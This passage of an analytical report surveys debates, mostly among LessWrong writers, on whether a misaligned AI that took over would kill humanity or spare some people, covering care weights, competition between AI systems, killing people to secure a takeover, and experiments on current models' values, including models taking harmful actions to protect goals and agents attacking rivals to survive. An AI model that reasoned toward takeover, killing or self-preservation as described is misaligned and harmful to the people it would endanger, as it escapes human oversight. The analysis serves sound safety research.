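Rivals might also race to other galaxies. *Space races*, a report on settling the universe as fast as possible, discusses the best strategy against a competitor from another species or from one's own civilisation. If two AI systems sent out equally fast probes from the solar system, the one that launched a month earlier would arrive first everywhere. The other could catch up by sending slightly faster probes. On a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a speed advantage of less than one part in ten billion would make up the month.

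This fits the advice in *To reduce astronomical waste* that a civilisation should take its time before setting out and then travel very fast, because speed matters more than the starting date. The advice is much less comforting in a race where both sides already launch their probes at the highest speed they can. A late start also matters more while industries are still doubling in size, when a month's lead can make one side twice as powerful as the other.

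### Would competition wear away weak care?

Competition could also change AI systems' values. Eli Tyre, a LessWrong member, argued this in 2024 in response to the reposted exchange between Soares and Christiano. He expected a great many AI systems to build further AI systems. Some would care more about humans than others, and some would be more careful about what they created. The systems best at seizing resources, and at building successors that were also good at this, would multiply. After many generations, the AI population would hold whatever values had spread most successfully, and those values would shape the universe from then on.

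Tyre thought that very small amounts of care would be especially likely to disappear in this process. Weak care would save humans only if some of the early systems had it and AI systems learned to coordinate before selection had acted on many generations. He would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate, since uncontrolled competition would waste resources they all wanted. He was less sure that they would learn in time. He also allowed for exceptions, such as one AI gaining an early lead over everyone else.

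Other writers have raised the same concern about values in general. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, discusses Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which is about competition among many agents. Because AI systems could copy themselves very quickly, they might compete so intensely that any value that didn't help them spread would disappear. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Joe Carlsmith examines several versions of the problem and concentrates on the one he considers hardest, in which good values are at an inherent disadvantage.

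An AI that cares weakly about people would be at very little disadvantage if that care took only a small, steady share of its resources. If two lines of AI systems were otherwise equal but one spent a millionth of its resources on humans in every generation, that line would take about 700,000 generations to fall to half the size of the other. If it spent a billionth, it would take about 700 million. But if caring about people meant pausing for a month while a rival doubled, the line would fall to half its rival's size in that month. Selection would then act strongly against even a very weak motive, because it would depend on how much growth the AI lost by pausing.

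Greenblatt gave Tyre a different answer. He argued that selection would favour AI systems that mostly care about long-run power, and that such a system could still care slightly about humans. It would behave like its most ruthless competitors for as long as gaining and keeping power required it, and act on its other values later. Its care for humans would not put it at a disadvantage during the competition, so selection would not remove that care.

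Tyre had partly anticipated this. He answered that selection could favour either useful values or patient, strategic behaviour, and that an AI with enough of one could manage with less of the other. He expected the earliest systems to be short-sighted and inconsistent, much as humans are, so selection would at first act mostly on their values. The fewer generations it took for patient systems to appear, the less care would be lost. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree largely about how soon AI systems would become good at long-term planning.

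Another participant objected that agents that pursue long-run power often die out, because short-term survival competes with that goal. Greenblatt saw no reason a capable AI couldn't look after its short-term survival as a means to its long-term aims. He added that keeping values stable was much harder in the past than it will be for AI systems. This seems a good answer for advanced systems that can reliably inspect and copy themselves, but a weaker one for the short-sighted early systems that worried Tyre.

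An AI that puts off acting on its concern for humans while it competes also needs the competition to end. Greenblatt accepted that if evolutionary pressure continued forever, every surviving system would eventually have to act much like one that cared only about power. An AI might then keep its concern for humans indefinitely and never be free to act on it. *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* discusses a similar plan, in which agents settle space first and pursue their other values afterwards. The agents would have to be patient enough to do this, and some aims can't be postponed.

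Greenblatt conceded to Tyre that in an all-out race, shelters might take so much time and so many resources that an AI with a care weight of one millionth or one billionth would not use them to save people. But he was fairly optimistic that AI systems would coordinate before their industry boiled the oceans. If they did not, a patient AI could win the race and still care about humans after everyone had died. If it cared about the particular people who had been alive, it would have nobody left to save, though an AI that only wanted humanity to exist might still try to restart it.

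## Would killing people make it easier to take or keep power?

Sheltering people would delay an AI that had already won. An AI that could still lose might have a different reason to kill them, to keep them from stopping it. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt distinguishes these killings from deaths caused by industrial expansion. He thinks slight care could save people from the expansion, but would probably not protect them from an AI that needed them dead to win.

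Suppose killing most people would raise an AI's chance of winning from 98.9 to 99 per cent. The AI would gain an extra 0.001 chance of everything within its reach. If its care weight is one billionth, the gain compares with its care for humans as follows:

0.001 ÷ 0.000000001 = 1,000,000

In this example, the AI would gain a million times as much by killing people as it would give up to save them. It would spare them only if doing so lowered its chance of winning by no more than one in a billion. Even a care weight of one thousandth would be barely enough to make it spare them.

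This assumes that the AI values a one-in-a-thousand chance of everything as much as a certain thousandth of everything. Many agents are more cautious. An AI that would be almost satisfied with a single galaxy might give people thousands of others once it had won, but refuse to take even a tiny extra risk for people's sake before then. Judging such an AI by its care weight would make it seem much safer than it was.

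While an AI is fighting for power, people's survival depends mainly on whether killing them would improve its chances of winning. If mass killing would provoke resistance that made the AI more likely to lose, even an AI that cared nothing for people would avoid it.

### Could humans build a rival?

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people would remain a danger after an AI had taken over, because they could build another superintelligence that might be a real problem for the first. The AI could make all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever people built next, or watch them closely enough to stop every attempt, even as they tried to get around the monitoring. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart for their material.

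*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article, describes the conflict between humans and misaligned AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would do better if they left each other alone, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. According to the article, each side would by default try to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would be very damaging. The article proposes giving AI systems certain legal rights to change these incentives. But an AI can disempower people without killing them, so the model alone does not show that an AI would choose to kill people en masse.

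One of Soares's readers doubted that humans could build a serious competitor. A superintelligence would be much better than humanity at designing the next superintelligence, so it should worry more about whether its own successors would share its aims than about human-built rivals. Those rivals would matter only if progress slowed soon after the first superintelligence appeared, so that latecomers could catch up. Another reader answered that an AI could face threats from both its successors and human-built rivals. It could, but an AI that kept improving would have less to fear from people each year.

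In the same thread, a commenter answered Soares's point about monitoring by suggesting that each person be given several superintelligent guards. If the guards used ten kilowatts per person, they would take a negligible share of the energy available to an AI with industry across the solar system. But guards for eight billion people would need four times as much energy as humanity uses today, which an AI that had only just taken over could not supply. By the time waste heat was about to warm Earth by 7°C, the guards would need less than 1 per cent of the AI's energy.

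The guards are therefore a good answer to Soares for an AI that has already built a large industry. They help people less during the takeover and the months after it. In that period, an AI might get by with guarding only the places where people could build a rival, since today's most capable AI systems need advanced chips and large data centres. But this would leave some risk, and an AI with a care weight of one billionth would accept almost none.

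### Taking away technology instead of lives

Another reader of Soares's post suggested that the AI could destroy humanity's technology and leave the people alone. The reader argued that humans have changed little biologically in 200,000 years, and that eight billion people without technology would not build a superintelligence any time soon.

The same reader noted that most people depend on global supply chains to survive, so this might be just as bad for them. About one billion people were alive in 1800, before industrial farming and transport, and probably no more than ten million before agriculture. If the world could support only as many people as it did in 1800, seven in eight would die. If people had to live by hunting and gathering, probably fewer than one in 800 would survive, since hardly anyone now knows how.

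The AI could do much less harm by destroying only what people would need to build a rival, such as chip factories and data centres, and leaving farms, medicines and transport alone. It would then have to keep watching in case people rebuilt what it had destroyed. It could also remove most technology and feed people itself, but this would require a large industry. Soares thought humanity was unlikely to end up confined to the solar system with primitive technology.

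### Why the AI's strength matters

Christiano thinks killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. Such an AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats. It might also be unable to ensure people were harmless without killing them. He considers the advantage negligible for a very powerful AI. In his reply to Soares, he estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion. An AI with a care weight of one billionth would accept both the use of resources and the remaining risk, but one with a care weight of one trillionth might still find the risk too high.

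*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that, for an AI with a strong enough advantage, the machinery needed to keep humanity safe and harmless would take only a fraction of the resources set aside for humanity. The AI would still have to care enough not to let people die when saving them would take almost no resources. The post compares this to humans, who probably would not want to let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out.

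An AI can also be too weak to benefit from mass killing. If it still relies on people to run power stations and make computer chips, it would harm itself by killing them. Greenblatt adds that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a while. People are probably in most danger when an AI no longer needs them but they could still defeat it.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought this danger was by far the most plausible route to total or near-total extinction. The commenter argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AI systems. Once there were enough robots to do without people, killing people could make the rest of the AI's plan simpler and more predictable. The commenter thought people would survive only if a single AI became overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, which Greenblatt seemed to consider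 unlikely.

Greenblatt replied that an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful by building up control gradually. He pointed to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems gain influence over several years until they take over. In his reading, killing large numbers of people at the end made almost no difference to the AI's chances, and killing them earlier would have made the outcome less certain and risked a stronger human response. An AI could therefore take over without needing mass death, but the AI in the scenario had time to wait. An AI might not have that time if it feared that humans were about to discover its plans or that a rival was about to strike.

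The number of AI systems also matters. Greenblatt argues that even if most misaligned systems would gain nothing from mass death, one of them might. If 20 systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being able to gain from it, the chance that at least one could would be about 64 per cent. Some systems would probably be too weak to take power, and their failed attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt notes that safety measures could prevent some of these deaths even if they did not prevent an eventual takeover.

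### Are human coups a good guide?

Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by the argument that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Many coups kill nobody. After the 1973 coup in Chile, Augusto Pinochet's government killed or "disappeared" about 3,000 people over 17 years, roughly three in every 10,000. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, as General Suharto rose to power after a failed coup attempt, the army and its allies killed perhaps 500,000 to a million people, at most about 1 per cent of the population. If an AI takeover killed 1 per cent of the world's population, 80 million people would die, but nearly everyone would survive.

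Several of Greenblatt's readers objected that coup leaders want a country to rule, so they gain less from winning if they kill the people who would work, pay taxes and serve in the army. An AI with robots would not need people to do these things.

Greenblatt answered that rulers of countries where most of the wealth comes from minerals need very few of their citizens, yet coups there are not especially deadly. Another reader replied that these rulers still need to sell the minerals, and that mass murder could bring sanctions. An AI that planned to take over the world would not need to trade with anyone. Greenblatt accepted that indiscriminate killing might help an AI in a way it does not help coup leaders, but still thought avoiding bloodshed would often be the best strategy for both.

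Coups show that a small group can take control of a state through its main institutions without fighting most of the population. They are weaker evidence of what an AI would do after taking control, because coup leaders rely on soldiers and officials. Many of these people would refuse to kill their own families and neighbours, which limits how much violence the leaders can order. An AI would face a similar limit while it depended on human helpers, but not once it had machines to replace them.

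### Would killing 90 per cent help more than killing 30 per cent?

Greenblatt also asked whether an AI would improve its chances by killing 90 per cent of people instead of 30 per cent. The answer depends on why it is killing them. If it wants to frighten governments into surrendering, it needs to leave alive people who can surrender, and further deaths after the first attacks may add little pressure. If it wants to break up organised resistance, it may succeed once armies, power grids and supply chains stop working, which could happen long before 90 per cent of people have died.

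Preventing people from ever building a rival could take many more deaths. If 30 per cent of people died, 5.6 billion would remain, about as many as were alive in the early 1990s. If 90 per cent died, 800 million would remain, about as many as in 1750, and they would still have modern books and any surviving machines. An AI determined to remove this danger by killing alone would have little reason to stop at 90 per cent.

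In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on LessWrong, Levin argues that such intermediate death tolls are less likely than Greenblatt thinks. He expects a conflict with a superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone, because he doubts that people would passively let an AI's industry kill them. If the oceans were about to boil, he thinks people would fight desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He sees few stable situations in which an AI kills billions but lets the survivors live because they cause it so little trouble.

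Levin also argues that societies can hold off a threat until their defences fail, and then suffer enormous losses quickly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of capacity, and an army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, he says, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill about a third or a half of the people on board.

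The comparison with airliners is loose, as Levin admits. Everyone on a plane goes through the same crash, whereas people are spread across the world and depend on different supplies of food and water. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, so a disaster can kill an intermediate share of a large population. But an AI, unlike the plague, might try to prevent the survivors from recovering. Levin's argument is stronger for an AI that sees every survivor as a threat than for one that stops killing once the survivors can't threaten it.

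Levin adds that an AI might not weigh its chances at all. He says that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a confused or deliberately malicious persona. A more powerful system in that state might try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. Levin acknowledges that advanced AI could be entirely different, and today's systems are weak evidence about one capable of taking over the world. But if such an AI did act this way, neither a strategic reason to spare people nor a slight wish to do so would protect them much.

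In another LessWrong discussion, one participant asked how a takeover could kill about a billion people without killing almost everyone. The participant could imagine an accident that killed millions, or an AI that killed nearly eight billion and scanned the rest, but found a toll of about a billion harder to imagine. The reply listed several possibilities, including a world war, extreme environmental damage, and an AI that controlled some countries and killed only the groups it considered dangerous. A war that killed the same share of humanity as the Second World War would now kill about 300 million people. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of the world's population.

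He was less sure about the upper limit on deaths. In 2023 he commented on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a bloody conflict between AI systems and humanity was reasonably likely but unlikely to kill more than 99 per cent of people. He later edited the comment to say that such a death toll was plausible.

### Survivors by accident or by choice

If an AI stopped killing once people no longer threatened it, the survivors would at first have survived by chance. They might be people who lived far from the fighting or could grow their own food. They would become a remnant population only if the AI then decided to keep them alive. If it didn't care about people at all, its expanding industry would probably kill them later.

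Slight care could now make a difference, because the AI would no longer be risking its victory. An AI with a care weight of one billionth might kill nearly everyone to slightly improve its chances of winning, and then build shelters for whoever was left. A smaller population would also be easier to guard. If one person in a thousand survived, guards using ten kilowatts per person would need about 80 billion watts, less than half a per cent of humanity's current energy use. The AI could supply that power almost immediately, although it could not have guarded eight billion people.

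An AI with species-directed care could also plan from the start to keep only a remnant of humanity alive. It could set aside a few thousand people in a secure place before the conflict and treat everyone else as a danger. This would barely reduce its chance of winning, and humanity would still exist.

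## Does caring a little mean being willing to pay a little?

An AI may prefer that humans survive and still refuse to give up anything to save them. Saving them would take resources that the AI could use for other things, and if its preference is weak, it may always want those other things more.

### A share, a price or a tie-breaker

An AI could care weakly about people in at least three ways. It might set aside a fixed share of its resources for them, such as a billionth. It might give up resources for them only up to a fixed limit, such as a billion stars. Or it might treat people only as a tie-breaker, choosing a universe with humans over an otherwise identical one without them, but refusing to give up even one star to keep them.

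If sheltering everyone delayed an AI by a month, about 30 billion stars would move out of its reach. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could lose 2 trillion stars, so it would build the shelters. An AI willing to give up at most a billion stars, however many it could reach, would let people die. Oddly, the same AI might save them if it could reach only a hundredth as many stars, because a month's delay would then lose 300 million, well below its limit.

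Greenblatt draws this distinction in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He means an AI that would still spend a billionth of its resources on people after learning it was extremely rich. He contrasts this with a preference worth a fixed amount, on which an agent would spend a smaller fraction of its wealth the richer it was.

The commenter he was answering thought that caring slightly about something doesn't imply devoting a slight percentage of resources to it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Even a shopper who liked some variety might be satisfied with five favourite fruits and never buy the tenth. The commenter worried that by preserving Earth, the AI would likewise give up a whole galaxy it could have filled with something it liked far more.

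Whether the shopper buys any apples depends on how quickly they tire of peaches. Suppose they have $100 and every piece of fruit costs $1. If the hundredth peach is worth as much to them as the first, value is linear, and swapping a peach for an apple always loses $5 of value and gains 5 cents. They would therefore buy 100 peaches, and with a million dollars they would buy a million.

Now suppose each extra peach is worth less than the one before, and the same goes for apples. If the shopper has *P* peaches and *A* apples, let their total value be

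100 × ln(*P*) + ln(*A*)

The natural logarithm, ln, grows more slowly as its input rises. One more peach adds about 100 ÷ *P*, and one more apple adds about 1 ÷ *A*. The shopper does best when these amounts are equal, so they buy a hundred times as many peaches as apples. With $100 they buy about 99 peaches and one apple, and with a million dollars they still spend about 1 per cent on apples. Peaches matter a hundred times as much as apples in both examples, but the shopper buys apples only when returns diminish.

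The same reasoning applies to an AI that gains a one-off benefit if humanity survives. If the value of its other aims grows in proportion to its resources, a month's delay means losing a quarter of a galaxy's worth of whatever it wants most. To accept the delay, it would have to value humanity's survival more than that, which is a lot for something it cares about only slightly. If the value of its other aims grows with the logarithm of its resources, only the fraction it loses matters, however many galaxies it has, and that fraction is about one part in 66 billion.

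An AI could also be much easier to satisfy. Suppose that with *R* galaxies it achieves *R* ÷ (*R* + 1) of everything it could want. One galaxy would give it half of what it wants, and 17 billion would give it almost all. Losing a quarter of a galaxy from the 17 billion would then reduce that share by less than one part in 10²¹, so almost any care for people would be enough for the AI to give up that much for them.

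An AI with a separate budget for kindness would also spend something on people. Christiano suggests that some agents resemble an economy of smaller agents with different preferences, and that we could ask what fraction of the smaller agents are kind. If the kind ones controlled a billionth of the resources, they could spend it on humans even if all the others wanted more galaxies. The commenter who raised the peaches thought this described some human behaviour reasonably well, but didn't fit a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn more reward.

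Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety, because he had defined caring slightly as being willing to spend a tiny share of one's resources. This definition makes his argument consistent, but it doesn't establish how likely an AI is to care in that way.

### Why wealth alone does not make an AI generous

Yudkowsky's 2024 post *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* is about an AI with no wish at all to help people. He compares it to Bernard Arnault, who could easily afford to give you $77 of his $170 billion, the same fraction as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Being able to afford it is no reason to expect him to do it. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more things than that he could buy.

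Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy the sunlight. He compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Arnault would have to want the cookie that much and be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this result assumes that both countries go on existing. A superintelligence would probably gain more by taking Earth's sunlight for itself than by trading it for what people could produce.

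Several readers disliked the comparison because Arnault does give money away. One estimated his donations at around $100 million, which is about 0.06 per cent of $170 billion and more than a million times $77. Another replied that Arnault gives to causes he chooses, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that nothing makes humanity special to an AI. A third thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. This is closer to the AI's situation, since people would be asking the AI to let them live rather than to give them a gift. But we find it plausible that Arnault would pay because he is human and we assume he would care a little about the aliens.

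Yudkowsky later clarified that he meant only that Arnault could spend $77 on a Lego set if he wanted to, and that whether he wants to matters far more than how rich he is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people would need only 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so even in a small solar system. The Arnault comparison therefore does not answer Greenblatt, who thinks the AI might want people to survive.

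### Are people generous only because they ignore scale?

Greenblatt argues from how people behave that an AI might give up a small fraction of its resources to spare humans. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare people just because they were using some of that matter first.

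The commenter objected that people behave this way because they are insensitive to scale, treating a billionth of a fortune as negligible without asking how much it would buy. The commenter thought it absurd to expect this of a superintelligence, because a mind that was generally bad at noticing large quantities would be worse at many other tasks. Greenblatt answered that an advanced AI might have preferences that do not grow in proportion to its resources, or that concern more than how matter ends up arranged.

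The commenter seems wrong that this kind of care would have to make an AI less capable. An AI could calculate exactly how many stars it would lose by delaying a month and still decide that killing eight billion people was not worth it. Similarly, someone who refuses to kill for money may know exactly what the money would buy. But while this shows that a capable AI could have such preferences, it gives no reason to expect training to produce them.

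### Many small concerns and one budget

Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong member, raised another problem in the comments on Greenblatt's notes. An AI might try to give humanity a small share of its resources but have a vast number of other concerns that matter to it just as much. The galaxies it would lose by pausing could serve those instead. Or it might look for the best use of each block of resources separately. Supporting people might always be a good use but never the best one, like the apples. Arnold thought Greenblatt had given too little reason to consider these possibilities less likely than an AI reserving a share for humanity.

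An AI that gave a billionth of its resources to each of a billion concerns would have nothing left. If it had a trillion equally important concerns, each would get a trillionth, and humanity's share would allow a delay of only two days. However, one delay could serve several concerns at once. An AI that wanted to preserve people, whales and old cities could move them all to safety in the same month.

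A reader of Yudkowsky's post wrote a satire about another kind of rival claim. In it, people beg a future GPT-100 to spare Earth, and it replies that GPT-99, GPT-98 and all its other predecessors would want an Earth too. It also says that the early humans who invented fire and language impress it more than the people who built the first AI systems. But even if a million predecessors each got a star, they would use less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the stars within reach. Rival claims would leave nothing for people only if there were an enormous number of them, or if the AI gave everything to its favourites.

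Arnold put the chance that an AI would spare people out of kindness at no more than about 25 per cent, and his own estimate was much lower. Greenblatt gave a 35 per cent chance that an AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. That share would be enough for a delay of about six and a half months. Arnold called Greenblatt's estimate high but "not crazy". Neither calculated these figures from a model of how AI systems acquire preferences.

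### Would an AI care at all?

Christiano bases his case on humans, the only highly intelligent minds we have observed. He puts their kindness towards weaker creatures above one millionth. As he reads them, Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90 per cent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to such kindness, a million times less than the human figure. He found this confidence surprising. He argues that human preferences are varied and messy, and that a mind with more separate preferences is more likely to have at least a trillionth of them be kind. He also argues that selection would hardly act against so little kindness.

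Expecting AI systems to be kind because humans are could mistake a human peculiarity for a typical trait of intelligent minds. Christiano thinks kindness differs in this respect from a trait like enjoying art. We would ask whether AI systems enjoy art because humans happen to like it, but any species that built a powerful AI would ask whether the AI was going to kill it, whether or not the species itself was kind.

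Yudkowsky had listed many features of human history that might explain our kindness, such as the need to exchange favours and the use of empathy to understand one another. Christiano replied that a long list makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would probably have some features of their own that produce it. For example, developers train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to behave helpfully towards users. He did accept one argument for a difference between humans and AIs. Evolution stopped shaping humans before they became very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it improves. If kindness were a disadvantage often enough in that training, it would eventually disappear.

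Humans are a single example, so they can't show how common kindness is among possible minds. But they do make it harder to defend being nearly certain that an AI would have none, unless there is a good reason to think that AI training differs from human evolution in this respect. Soares summarised Christiano's reasoning in a similar way. The estimated chance of some kindness starts at about 50 per cent, and details of human development might lower it to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent.

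### What would the AI be caring about?

Soares replied that there are many ways to care about the "preferences" of "weak agents", and that most of them do not turn out well for the agents. An AI could grant people any wish that took few resources, and only the most careful people might survive what they wished for. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. It could answer such questions very differently from us without making any mistake in its reasoning.

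He also doubted that humans care the way Christiano described. For $5, he might satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world. But as with the apples and peaches, he wouldn't if the same $5 could do something he valued more, such as helping the fish become creatures that understood friendship. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave an example in which conscious aliens have a moral tradition of building a machine that will turn them all into paperclips, including their children. The reader expected many humans to demand that someone stop the aliens by force.

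Christiano answered that ordinary people who wanted to help another species would ask it what it wanted, and would try something else if it strongly disliked their plan. They wouldn't need a complete theory of its deepest wishes to avoid murdering it. Soares worried more that creatures could agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start, as teenagers might if they could make their current philosophies permanent.

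Oliver Habryka, another participant, thought kindness might change as a mind reflected on it. He could imagine concluding that favouring the beings alive in 2022 was no kinder than favouring beings who could exist instead. An AI that reached this view might replace people with minds it considered more deserving. Christiano did not believe that long reflection would lead humans to give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures, and he expected most people to find the suggestion implausible.

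The argument led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's reasoning plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky and Soares still defend the main argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. For example, an AI with every human value except the desire for novelty might make everyone repeat the same "best" day forever. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever ideas it came across in training, and they would not expect most such preferences to survive once it began to reflect on and modify itself. If a wish for "free people getting what they want" did survive, they expect the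 AI's other preferences to distort it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, which they offer as illustrations rather than predictions, include an AI that grants one person's wish for humanity to be destroyed and another that holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A third counts nearly all animals equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. People stay alive in several of the examples, sometimes in terrible conditions. The examples therefore give more support to the claim that weak care would not give people a good future than to the claim that it would let them die.

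The commenter who compared people to apples pointed out that small motives could also be harmful. An AI might slightly want to make Earth beautiful or restore its ecosystems, and remove the people to do it. Greenblatt replied that an AI could satisfy such a wish and still keep people alive elsewhere with very few resources. This reply works only if the AI also wants people to live, because a wish for an Earth without people gives it no reason to keep them alive elsewhere.

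### What today's models show

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates how much language models appear to value different quantities of things, such as human lives and the wellbeing of particular individuals, and calculates exchange rates between them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of an average middle-class American. These results suggest that a model can give human lives some value without valuing them equally or putting them first.

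The study fits logarithmic curves to these quantities, so each extra life adds less value than the one before. The same kind of diminishing return led the shopper to buy an apple. But these curves describe only how a model values human lives and wellbeing, and an AI's willingness to spare people would also depend on how much it valued its 17-billionth galaxy.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's preferences between countries also shift with the context in which it is deployed. If so, one set of answers may not reveal values that the model would apply in every situation.

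Even consistent answers may not affect how a model behaves. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted its further choices with 94 per cent accuracy on average. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. The judges were other language models, which compared the pieces without knowing which outcome was on offer.

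The models did not work measurably harder for the outcomes they ranked highly, as they should have if they cared about them as people might. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to improve, since work done under a direct instruction to make an effort beat work done under the normal prompt in 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They did worse when success would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against prompts with no sponsor. This suggests that training had taught them to avoid helping with recognisably harmful causes, but not to work harder for the lives they said they preferred to save.

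Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested a choice closer to the one an AI would face after a takeover. They first asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to compare goals by importance and harms by severity, with stakes that ranged from short delays to 100 deaths. They then gave the model a goal that it could keep only by causing harm. Together, the two rankings explained more than half of the variation in its choices in cases held back for testing. A more important goal made the model more willing to cause harm, by about the same amount whatever the harm was. This looks more like weighing harm to people against the importance of the goal than like following a rule that protects people or reserving a fixed share of resources for them.

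In this experiment, the model's one-word choices almost perfectly predicted what it did next when it had to use a software tool. The result was less clear when the model had to discover the conflict by searching a simulated mailbox. It caused harm less often there, but mostly because it never got far enough to either cause harm or refuse. Someone who looked only at the low rate of harm might have mistaken this for concern about people. The findings also come from one fairly small model.

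Other experiments measure how models treat each other. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), pairs of AI agents had to survive as their resources ran out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared its resources in 83.3 per cent of trials with the default prompt. All the reported attack and sharing rates are multiples of one sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials. The difference between GPT-4o's two attack rates still suggests that a small change in wording can greatly affect behaviour.

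Researchers could distinguish a fixed share from a fixed price by offering a model increasingly large budgets and checking whether it keeps giving away the same fraction. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fifteen economic choice tests, two of which use budget lines, where a chooser trades one good against another at a set price. Similar tests could show which form of care a present model's choices most resemble, but not whether the model would behave the same way if it really controlled billions of galaxies.

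A far more capable system might also make long plans instead of giving quick answers. The commenter who proposed the peaches example imagined a model that chooses partly at random but favours options it cares about more. Suppose it picks "preserve Earth" in one of every hundred quick answers. If preserving Earth takes ten steps and the model chooses afresh at each one, it will complete the plan once in 10²⁰ attempts. A more consistent planner would not reconsider at random, but it might always choose its favourite option and so never preserve Earth.

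Today's models have also learned to answer in ways that people approve of. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice. It might behave well because it cares about people, because it is imitating people who do, or because kind answers earned rewards in training. These motives could produce the same answers in a test but very different behaviour once the AI no longer needed anyone's approval.

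## Would an AI that cares about humanity keep everyone, or only a few?

An AI with person-directed care counts every death as a loss, so after saving four billion people, it has as much reason to save the next person as it had to save the first. An AI with species-directed care gets nearly everything it wants from the first few thousand people, because they are enough to keep the species going. Two such AIs could therefore have the same care weight and still treat most people alive today very differently.

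### How many people would be worth keeping?

An illustration with made-up numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an AI has species-directed care and places this value on keeping *n* humans:

*w* × (1 − e^(−*n* ÷ 10,000))

Here *w* is the AI's care weight, one in 10 billion, and e is about 2.718. The value rises quickly and then levels off. Keeping 10,000 people alive gives the AI 63 per cent of the maximum value it could get from humanity's survival, and keeping 50,000 gives it more than 99 per cent.

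Suppose also that saving all eight billion people would use 1.7 parts in 100 billion of the AI's resources, roughly what it would lose through a month's delay. If everyone accounts for an equal part of this, saving one person costs about 2 parts in 10²¹. The AI can afford to save everyone, since humanity's survival is worth about six times as much to it as the whole rescue would cost. But it does better by adding people only until the next one is worth less to it than they cost. If *c* is the cost of one person, that happens at

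*n* = 10,000 × ln(*w* ÷ (10,000 × *c*)) ≈ 154,000

About one person in 52,000 would live. The AI would get all but two ten-millionths of the value it could get from humanity, and would lose only as much as it would from a 50-second delay.

Caring more about humanity would hardly change this. If the AI's care weight were ten times as large, it would keep another 23,000 people. Even at a care weight of one thousandth, where Greenblatt's "large" motives begin, it would keep only about 315,000.

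How quickly the value levels off matters far more. If we replace the 10,000 in the formula with a million, the AI keeps about 11 million people. With 100 million it keeps about 600 million, and with three billion it keeps everyone. The shape of the curve matters too. *Utility Engineering* fitted logarithmic curves to how language models value lives, and these curves flatten but never level off. An AI that valued *n* people in proportion to ln(*n*), and gave all eight billion a total value of one in 10 billion, would keep about two billion of them. If its care weight were four times as large, it would keep everyone.

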